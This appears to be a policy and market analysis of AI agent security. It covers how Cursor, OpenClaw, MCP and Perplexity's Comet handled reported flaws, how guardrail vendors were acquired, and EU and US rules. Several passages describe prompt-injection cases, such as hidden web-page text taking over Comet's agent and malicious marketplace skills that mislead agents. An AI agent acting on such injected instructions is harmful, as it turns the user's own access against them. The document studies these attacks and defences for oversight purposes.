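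Mindgard was right about the substance. The remedy was well known and did not inconvenience honest users, and Cursor adopted it after saying that customers were responsible for what they opened. Even if July 13 is the correct date, Cursor received private reports for almost seven months without fixing the problem, and did so only just before publication.

AI guardrails are hard to blame for the delay, because the flaw didn't involve the model and a filter for prompts and replies would have had nothing to inspect. Mindgard advised users to block such programs with Windows' own controls or to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine, and didn't recommend its own product. Cursor's optional setting is more likely to have taken the place of the fix, much like Microsoft's optional policy on Office macros.

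### What OpenClaw changed, and what it kept

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, run commands and answer messages. Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment, originally called Clawdbot. Google's malware-scanning service, VirusTotal (2026), warned on February 2, 2026 that an attack on the agent could reach essentially the user's entire system unless the user had sandboxed it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes the agent as typical of its kind, and argues that its broad permissions, weak isolation and poorly controlled add-ons make one another worse.

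The project first tightened its gateway, the part that passes messages and commands to the agent. In early versions, skipping the setup wizard could leave the gateway open to any program on the same computer, with no password needed. Two code changes, *fix: harden gateway auth defaults* and *fix: require gateway auth by default*, made the gateway require a password, a token or a recognised network identity. A later change, *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap and explicit mode none*, restored the no-login option, but only for users who explicitly choose it. MCP's official kits could likewise require a login for remote servers unless someone explicitly opts out.

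These changes came in early 2026, when researchers were publicising gateways that strangers could reach over the internet. One of the researchers, Jamieson O'Reilly, soon became the project's lead security adviser.

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, come mostly from a public marketplace named ClawHub. On February 1, 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills there, about one in eight, were malicious, and that 335 of those belonged to a single campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Six days later, OpenClaw announced in *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal for Skill Security* that VirusTotal would scan every skill on the marketplace.

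The system first looks up a fingerprint of the skill in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of it, a language model summarizes what the skill's instructions and code do. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks the download, and it rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw admits this is "not a silver bullet", because a skill can mislead an agent in plain English without containing any malware.

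This is the clearest recent example of an outside product improving default security. OpenClaw's users get the scan without buying anything or changing a setting. At the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) went further and announced that its software would refuse by default to install an add-on if a built-in scan failed or found dangerous code. The scanners also make mistakes. In one month, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious. Skills from elsewhere on the internet don't pass through ClawHub.

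OpenClaw has deliberately kept another default, which lets the agent run commands on the computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's *Security* describes the product's defaults as "conservative". That is fair for network access, since a normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer and most chat channels ignore requests from strangers until the owner approves them. It is less accurate for command execution, since the agent can run any command its owner could.

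In *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, the project argues in its defence that approval requests don't work well, because they arrive faster than anyone can read them and users turn them off after a few minutes. OpenClaw is experimenting with fewer requests, based on whether a command fits the task. For users who want more protection now, it publishes a stricter configuration that denies commands altogether. Adversa AI was promoting an outside alternative, SecureClaw, by February 19, when *A practical guide to the OpenClaw threat model* (Sergey, 2026) presented it as an answer to prompt injection, stolen passwords and malicious skills.

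Steinberger complains that critics exaggerate. *Agents of Chaos* describes how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* objects that the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the computer and left the sandbox off, then wrote as if this were the default setup. The objection is partly fair, since the researchers did loosen the settings, but an ordinary user's agent also runs commands without approval and has no sandbox unless the user turns it on.

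### Comet's repeated repairs

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that reads pages and acts on them. In July 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported that text hidden in a web page could take over the agent. Perplexity released a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later version seemed to solve the problem, so Brave published its findings on August 20. It then discovered that some attacks still worked. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave to fix the flaw.

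Schulhoff argues that such flaws can't be patched without removing many of the browser's features, and puts Cursor in the same category. This view is too pessimistic about Cursor, whose search-path flaw had a complete and familiar fix, but it describes Comet better. Perplexity responded quickly, so its repeated repairs to Comet are not good evidence of neglect, though it could still limit what Comet's agent does after reading an untrusted page.

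### Six defaults compared

Comet has no entry in the table below because Perplexity had no complete fix to switch on.

| Default | Reported by | Maker's first answer | Time until it changed | Outside product on offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP: remote servers need no login | Zhou and colleagues, among others | Added a login standard but left it optional | Still optional in July 2026, 20 months after launch | Yes (Waxell) |
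| MCP: official kits run the command they receive | OX Security | "Expected" behaviour | No change announced by July 2026 | Yes (Dumbris) |
| Cursor: one approval covers later changes | Check Point | Accepted the report | 13 days | None found |
| Cursor: may run a program planted in a project | Mindgard | Out of scope | Seven to eight months | General security tools only |
| OpenClaw: marketplace skills go unscanned | Koi | Brought in VirusTotal | 6 days | Yes, and OpenClaw adopted it |
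| OpenClaw: agent runs commands without approval | Many researchers | Intentional | Unchanged in September 2026 | Yes (SecureClaw) |

Outside products were on sale for all three of the defaults that haven't changed, which is consistent with the substitution hypothesis, but the weak defaults came first. MCP's login was already optional when hardly anyone used MCP, and Dumbris advertised a product in response to Anthropic's refusal. The products may still make it easier for a maker to keep refusing, but none of the makers' statements shows that.

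The inconvenience to users and developers explains the results better. Scanning skills and asking for approval again after a change are minor inconveniences, but compulsory logins slow down every developer who builds a remote server, and constant approval requests make an agent tiresome to use. Makers changed only the defaults they could fix with little inconvenience. The planted-program flaw is the exception, because Cursor took months to fix it even though the fix caused little inconvenience. A mishandled report and Cursor's narrow view of its own responsibility seem to have caused much of that delay.

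The two Cursor flaws in the table also show why delay alone proves little about the effect of outside products. Cursor's developer took 13 days to fix one and more than six months to fix the other, and no product aimed at either flaw seems to explain the difference. A convincing test would compare fix times for many similar flaws, some with an outside remedy on sale and some without, but nobody appears to have run one.

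Published cases are also a biased sample. When a maker tightens a default before anyone complains, the only public record may be a line in its release notes. A flaw that a researcher reports and the maker never fixes may also stay secret if the researcher gives up. Disputes like the one between Cursor and Mindgard are easy to find because one side wanted publicity.

### When the customer is responsible

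Cursor, Anthropic and OpenClaw each declined to make a change, saying that the software was working as intended or that somebody else had to manage the risk. None told customers to buy a guardrail. Cursor pointed to its own optional setting, Anthropic left the check to application developers, and OpenClaw recommends its own sandbox and separate agents for people who don't trust one another. OpenClaw's network protection comes closest to relying on an add-on. The software can route traffic through a proxy that blocks dangerous addresses, but the user has to supply the proxy.

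Sharing responsibility with customers is sensible when they can see the decision they are making and have a workable alternative. OpenClaw warns clearly in its documentation that everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, so a company that gives strangers access to the same agent as its finance staff can't reasonably blame OpenClaw. Cursor showed users no on-screen warning that opening a folder could run a program from it.

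It is harder to hold the customer responsible for prompt injection, because an agent's owner chooses who may give it orders but usually can't choose who sends it email. OpenClaw normally takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or the sandbox. An agent on default settings has no approval step or sandbox to get past when it runs a command. Under this rule, weaker defaults mean that fewer attacks count as flaws, although the harm to the user is the same.

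### Researchers who also sell protection

Apart from Zhou and colleagues, most of the people named here who found the flaws work for companies that sell security. Their reports also helped people who bought nothing from those companies. Check Point's private report led to a better default in less than two weeks, and Koi's count of malicious skills came six days before free scanning for everyone. VirusTotal's warning about skills, published five days before the partnership, was good advertising, but it also helped OpenClaw's users.

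The same commercial motive produces many poor reports. Steinberger wrote that "the security industry rewards disclosure, not repair", and that every official flaw number against OpenClaw is a career trophy. Between January 10 and April 30, 2026, the project received 1,309 reports and closed 746 (57%) as invalid, including 95 (87%) of the 109 that the finders or the system had marked critical. Each invalid report takes time that the maintainers could have spent on repairs.

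However, OpenClaw decides which reports are valid, and its rules exclude problems that result from its chosen defaults. Steinberger also has an interest in defending the project, and he now runs a team at OpenAI, which supports OpenClaw. Even by the project's own count, 535 reports led to published advisories, nearly five a day. OpenClaw has since turned past reports into 148 automatic rules that check new code for the same mistakes. A maker that uses outside reports this way can prevent some future flaws.

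Security vendors sometimes push for a safer default instead of selling a remedy. Mindgard campaigned for one in Cursor, while Dumbris promoted a product by pointing to Anthropic's refusal to change MCP. A guardrail could do little about Cursor's flaw, so Mindgard was unlikely to lose many sales if Cursor fixed it. A change to MCP, however, would have removed one of the reasons to buy the product Dumbris promoted. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they fit the earlier prediction that vendors will press hardest for fixes that don't compete with their products.

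## What drives sales of AI guardrails: audits, rules and acquisitions

Vendors sell what customers will pay for, and so far that is mostly filters. The AI Defense Matrix Catalog listed 239 products in 2026, the largest group being those that protect or monitor running AI systems. It maps them onto a grid of 48 cells, which crosses eight kinds of asset, such as the model itself or an agent's login credentials, with six jobs, such as detecting an attack or recovering from one. Almost half of the products cover the same cell, the protection of data passing through a running system, which includes prompts, retrieved documents and an agent's memory. More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only nine products help respond to an incident, and two help with recovery. The maintainers searched specifically for more and mostly found announcements, promised features and ordinary recovery tools with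 an AI label.

A filter is much easier to sell than help with responding to an attack. If a hotel's AI agent pays a forged invoice, someone has to stop the agent, phone the bank, work out what else the agent read that week and decide when to turn it back on. Software can help with some of this, but most of it takes people who know the hotel. A filter works in much the same way for a hotel as for a bank, often needs no change to the agent, and produces a count of blocked messages that the buyer can show to a manager. Buyers can see that the filter is running even if they can't judge how well it works.

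Some of the best protections earn vendors little because they are hardly products at all. The hotel can stop the payment with a list of approved accounts, and it can stop an agent from sending mail by removing the tool that lets it do so.

The catalogue counts products, not sales, and about a third of its coverage entries are for side features. It also leaves out general governance software, so companies may already own tools that belong in some of the empty cells, under another name.

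### Guardrails inside security suites

At least 24 of the catalogue's products, more than one in ten, have already changed hands. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, from autumn 2025, lists eight purchases by established security companies over 18 months. The prices it gives, some estimated, add up to a little over $2.5 billion. The buyers wanted expert staff, finished products and early customers, but most of all, according to Forrester, they "wanted to avoid being the only major player without an AI security story", which is a reason to own a guardrail whether or not it works well.

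Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on July 22, 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Forrester put the price at $650 million. Three months later, the company announced that it had finished building Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

Protect AI had also made LLM Guard, the free toolkit that lost its maintainers in July 2026. Its last release was in May 2025, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, two months before the purchase went through. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* reports that the code became read-only on July 9, 2026. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a replacement, and attributes the closure to priorities shifting after an acquisition. That is plausible, although free projects are also abandoned without an acquisition. The licence still allows anyone to copy and repair the code. LLM Guard's users were never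 at the baseline, because they had to install it, but it gave companies a filter without a licence fee, and its detectors will now fall behind new attacks.

SentinelOne announced in August 2025 that it would buy Prompt Security, which protects employees from risky AI applications. The companies did not disclose the price, but SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes of a price between $250 million and $300 million, more than ten times what the start-up had raised. According to Forrester, the aim is to monitor AI use from within SentinelOne's existing suite.

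F5, whose older products include web application firewalls, bought CalypsoAI in September 2025 for $180 million, according to CalypsoAI. F5 renamed the product F5 AI Guardrails when the deal closed (F5, 2025) and put it on general sale in January 2026 for use with any company's models.

Lakera's filter is harder to follow because its name has changed. When Check Point announced the purchase in September 2025, CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* called the two main products Lakera Red and Lakera Guard. It said the terms were undisclosed, but Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives a price in its headline. The press release now on Check Point's website calls the products Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security, while a Check Point privacy sheet (2026) uses "Check Point AI Guardrails (Lakera Guard)".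 Customers can still buy the filter, but anyone looking up its test results needs to know its old name.

Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, F5 and Check Point don't make the AI models and agents that their customers use, so these four acquisitions can protect only those customers. Microsoft, by contrast, could put Defender on every Windows computer because it makes Windows. The acquisitions may still raise average protection considerably if the filters are included in firewalls or antivirus suites that thousands of companies already own. Forrester tells security chiefs to ask whether the new features will come with the suite or cost extra. The new owners also have no model of their own to favour, so they have a strong reason to keep the filters working with all models.

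### When an AI company is the buyer

Promptfoo is a tool developers use to test applications before release, not a guardrail. It sends hostile prompts and reports which ones work. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy the company and planned to build the tool into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The terms are undisclosed. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on the tool, and promised to keep it open source and keep supporting other companies' models.

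Eight months later that promise still held. Cankurt's *Promptfoo* describes a free core, a paid tier for large companies, and support for models from Anthropic and Google. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own service for testing AI applications, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo.

A platform maker that buys a security product can raise the level of protection all its users get, as Google did when it bought the spam filter Postini. Webster and D'Angelo intend to build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI's "model and infrastructure layers", where it could help people whose apps come from developers who never run a security test. Until OpenAI includes it by default, Promptfoo helps only where a developer installs it and fixes the problems it finds.

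The deal also gives OpenAI ownership of a popular, previously independent tool for testing its models. This resembles the problem Anderson complained about, where vendors pay their own evaluators. The risk is smaller here because the code is public, so outsiders can check whether the tests have become easier for OpenAI's models and, if so, keep using an older version.

Harvey, which makes AI agents for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI in September 2026. The start-up's free framework for adding guardrails to an application had more than 250,000 downloads a month, according to Harvey (2026). Guardrails AI's founders and staff will work on Harvey's agents. The announcement does not cover the framework's future or the start-up's other customers.

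Those customers had already lost one service. Guardrails AI ran some of the framework's checks on its own servers, which it scheduled to shut down on August 6, a month before the deal. It told users to run the models on their own computers and turned its checks into public packages that need no account. The checks therefore don't depend on what Harvey decides, but somebody has to keep them up to date. The last change to the code dates from August 26, according to beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated tracker, though a month without changes is weak evidence that maintenance has stopped. In late October, Cankurt was still recommending Guardrails AI as a replacement for LLM Guard.

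For a law firm that uses Harvey, a third-party guardrail is now built in, so the firm doesn't have to buy or install anything more. Everybody else has one fewer independent supplier. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI models, bought the guardrail company Chatterbox Labs but says it will keep supporting outside companies whose security products run on the platform.

| Company bought | Buyer | Price | What became of the product |
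|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, July 2025 | $650 million (Forrester) | Part of Prisma AIRS; free LLM Guard archived |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne, announced August 2025 | $250–300 million (press report) | Intended for SentinelOne's suite |
| CalypsoAI | F5, September 2025 | $180 million (company statement) | On sale as F5 AI Guardrails, for any model |
| Lakera | Check Point, announced September 2025 | $300 million (press report) | On sale as Check Point AI Guardrails |
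| Promptfoo | OpenAI, announced March 2026 | Undisclosed | Free core; still tests rivals' models |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey, September 2026 | Not announced | Public packages remain; hosted service closed |

### A quarter of a billion dollars in six weeks

New vendors replace the ones that disappear. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on July 20 that Neo Security had raised $100 million to build a "secure control layer", and Arghire (2026) reported on September 3 that HiddenLayer had raised the same amount for AI runtime security. Townsend (2026) reported that AIR Security, a startup that makes a firewall for AI agents, had come out of stealth with $50 million. Most rounds are much smaller. Mike Privette analyzed three years of security funding and found that AI security accounted for 9% of deals but only 3% of the money. His figures cover every kind of AI security, including AI that defends ordinary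 systems.

AIR's firewall inspects the skills, plug-ins and MCP servers that agents use. If one turns out to be malicious, the customer can see which agents depend on it and revoke it everywhere. AIR's researchers found that more than 17,800 public add-ons, installed 6.7 million times in total, take instructions from unvetted outside sources, according to Salivio (2026), in *AIR launches AI firewall with USD $50 million backing*. The company also runs a marketplace of add-ons it has already checked.

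OpenClaw users get a similar check free, because VirusTotal scans every skill on OpenClaw's public marketplace. AIR sells its check to large organisations whose agents get add-ons from many sources, some of which do no scanning. If all the big marketplaces scanned their add-ons, AIR would lose some business, but companies would probably still pay to see what their agents have installed and to switch it off.

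AIR's investors expect the opposite. Patrick Backhouse, a partner at Greenoaks, told Salivio that "this layer will become mandatory to enterprise cybersecurity". An investor in AIR has reason to say so, but the forecast shows what investors are betting on. Guardrails can become mandatory only if the weakness lasts, but if auditors or regulators required them, customers would keep paying for them even after platform makers had improved their defaults.

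But investors don't need the weakness to last very long. Prompt Security reportedly raised less than $30 million and sold for roughly ten times that about two years after its founding. A start-up that hopes for a similar sale has little reason to care about revenue ten years from now. The founders of JetStream, a newer vendor, say they are not looking for a quick exit (Alspach, 2026, *How JetStream Aims To Build A ‘Lasting’ AI Security Platform*). Customers have reason to ask whether a vendor plans to sell, since a sale can close the service they depend on.

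### Why companies buy

Nobody seems to have published an independent survey of why companies bought guardrails. Palo Alto Networks says 78% of organisations are transforming themselves with AI but only 6% have the guardrails to do so securely. It doesn't say whom it asked or what counted as a guardrail, and it sells guardrails itself. WhiteHat's 2013 survey is better evidence, though it covers an older market. In that survey, compliance was narrowly the top reason for fixing flaws.

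Convenience is probably the main attraction of guardrails for the people who build AI systems. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that developers work under time pressure and can add a guardrail without retraining the model, update it on its own schedule and use it for many applications. They add that teams often treat guardrails as the main safety mechanism and not as a backup. Guardrails then substitute for other safeguards inside the customer's own company, because a team that relies on a filter has less reason to limit what its agent can do.

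Burt and colleagues work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI governance software, so they gain if companies decide that guardrails aren't enough. But their legal argument is sound. A chatbot can give plausible but wrong medical advice, or treat applicants unequally, without using a word that a filter would flag. They want lawyers to ask not only whether a company has guardrails, but also what the guardrails miss and what happens when they fail.

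Companies nevertheless buy guardrails because customers ask whether they have them, and that is the easiest question to answer. Large companies send their suppliers security questionnaires, which have begun to include questions about AI. Suppose a hotel chain asks a supplier how its booking agent withstands prompt injection. The supplier could explain that the agent can't see other guests' data or spend money, so a successful injection would achieve little. That is an excellent answer, but someone at the hotel chain has to understand it, whereas the supplier can name a well-known filter in one line.

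Audits work in a similar way. In SOC 2, the most common kind of security audit for American software companies, the company describes its own controls and the auditor tests whether they operate. A filter logs every decision, and an auditor can quickly sample the log. F5 advertises "accessible audit trails and ready-made templates by regulatory framework". Investigators also need logs after an attack. But confirming that the filter ran doesn't show that it stopped anything, which was Ristic's worry about firewalls under the payment-card rule.

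Insurers could raise or lower demand for guardrails. When ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring multi-factor login and newer kinds of antivirus, and companies bought both to keep their cover. Some insurers have instead been backing away from AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI losses from general liability policies. A company with that exclusion pays for more of its own losses, so it has a stronger reason to want protection that works. A discount for owning a guardrail would encourage sales, but would encourage security only if the insurer tested the guardrail.

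Companies that use several AI models have more reason to buy third-party guardrails, because one product can apply the same rules to all of them. Model makers have little reason to offer this for their rivals' models.

Gartner, whose advice large technology buyers follow closely, encourages this. F5's announcement of the CalypsoAI deal, reproduced in ChannelDrive's *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI to bring advanced AI guardrails for enterprise*, quotes Gartner as saying that businesses "must retain independence from any single AI model or hosting provider". The same passage distinguishes the market by its independence from model makers' own products. A buyer who follows Gartner's definition will therefore mostly compare outside products with one another, even though the built-in safeguards may already provide some of the protection the buyer needs.

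### What the rules require, and of whom

The old payment-card rule let website owners install a filter instead of having the site's code reviewed. None of the main rules and standards for AI products gives platform makers a similar choice. But the legally binding duties are narrow, and most don't apply yet.

| Rule or standard | Who must act | In force | Does a filter bought by the customer satisfy it? |
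|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, secure defaults | Makers of software and connected devices | From December 11, 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that develops the system or markets it as its own | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | No, though the developer may use one |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The model's maker | Since August 2025 | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Voluntary | In part |
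| US secure-by-design pledge | Companies that sign it | Voluntary | No |

**The Cyber Resilience Act** comes closest to regulating defaults. Anyone who sells software or connected devices in the European Union will have to supply them "with a secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates. The maker can agree on different terms only with a business customer, for a product tailor-made for that customer. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

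The Act judges a product as the maker supplies it, so a filter the customer buys later doesn't count. The maker could license an outside company's filter, build it in and turn it on, which would protect every user. Cursor would fall under the Act because customers install it and many pay for it. Its maker would have to consider foreseeable uses, which certainly include a programmer opening a stranger's folder. "Shared responsibility" would probably not excuse a default setting that runs a program planted in that folder.

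However, the Act would not cover several of the products in the previous section. It mostly excludes services that people use through a website, unless they are part of a product the customer installs. It also exempts free software that nobody sells, and puts only light duties, without fines, on the foundations that look after it. OpenClaw and the official MCP development kits may therefore face little direct pressure, but a company that builds them into a commercial product is responsible for the whole product.

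It is also unclear what a secure default means for an agent that reads strangers' mail. The Act leaves much to the maker's assessment of the risks. If prompt injection has no complete remedy, as David C believes, no such agent can literally be free of known exploitable flaws, and regulators will have to decide how much resistance to injection is enough. They could improve baseline security most by examining what the agent is allowed to do after an injection succeeds, because makers can set those limits today.

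The Act may even treat the add-on more strictly than the platform. Makers of ordinary software can assess their own products, but firewalls need an outside assessment. If regulators classify AI firewalls as firewalls, their vendors will need that outside assessment, while the makers of the agents they protect may not.

The Act's reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026. Makers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, even if it was sold before that date, and must also tell affected users. In the earlier worked example, a maker fixed its default when its share of the losses rose. Compulsory reporting should raise that share by making it harder for makers to quietly blame the customer.

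**The AI Act** requires security only for some systems. Its high-risk list covers uses such as ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit, but not an agent that pays a hotel's invoices. High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour and, where appropriate, include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. The Act doesn't name prompt injection, but it lists a similar attack that uses inputs designed to make a model err.

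This duty falls on the company that develops the system or puts its own name on it. An employer that buys an applicant-ranking agent has to follow the instructions, monitor the agent and keep its logs, but it can't take over the developer's duty by adding a filter. An employer that builds its own agent on another company's model counts as the developer and will probably want a guardrail. It would find plenty of products that prevent and detect attacks, but the catalogue lists only nine that respond to them.

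An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. For uses such as hiring, they now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, they apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The delay gives vendors more time to sell guardrails as preparation, but customers have less reason to buy soon.

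Makers of the most capable general-purpose models got no such delay. Since August 2025 they have had to test their models against attack and protect them adequately, and the Act's introduction lists the circumvention of safety measures among the dangers. For now, the Act requires more security from the makers of the largest models than from the businesses that build on them. The weak rule that Laufer and colleagues modelled did the reverse, binding only the specialist.

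**ETSI**, a European standards body, has published the most detailed of these texts. Its baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles. Developers should test a system's security before release and give it only the permissions its job requires. Whoever runs the system should log what it does and watch for changes in its behaviour. A guardrail could supply much of the logging and some of the monitoring, but it doesn't address excessive permissions unless it also controls tool calls. The standard is voluntary. It will matter most if large customers copy it into contracts and questionnaires, and its effect will then depend on whether they ask about permissions or only about filters.

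**American policy** has moved away from requirements. Under rules from 2022, federal agencies were supposed to buy only software whose maker had signed a statement that it followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew those rules in January 2026, saying they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the statement. The criticism is partly fair, because a buyer learns little about a product's defaults from a signed form, but no stricter requirement has replaced it.

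CISA launched a voluntary pledge in May 2024, and more than 300 companies have signed it. They promise to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords, fewer flaws across whole classes, and better evidence for customers who suspect an intrusion. None of the goals deals specifically with AI agents, and a company that misses them faces no penalty. The government can still put pressure on a supplier without a rule, as it did in 2023 over Microsoft's security logs.
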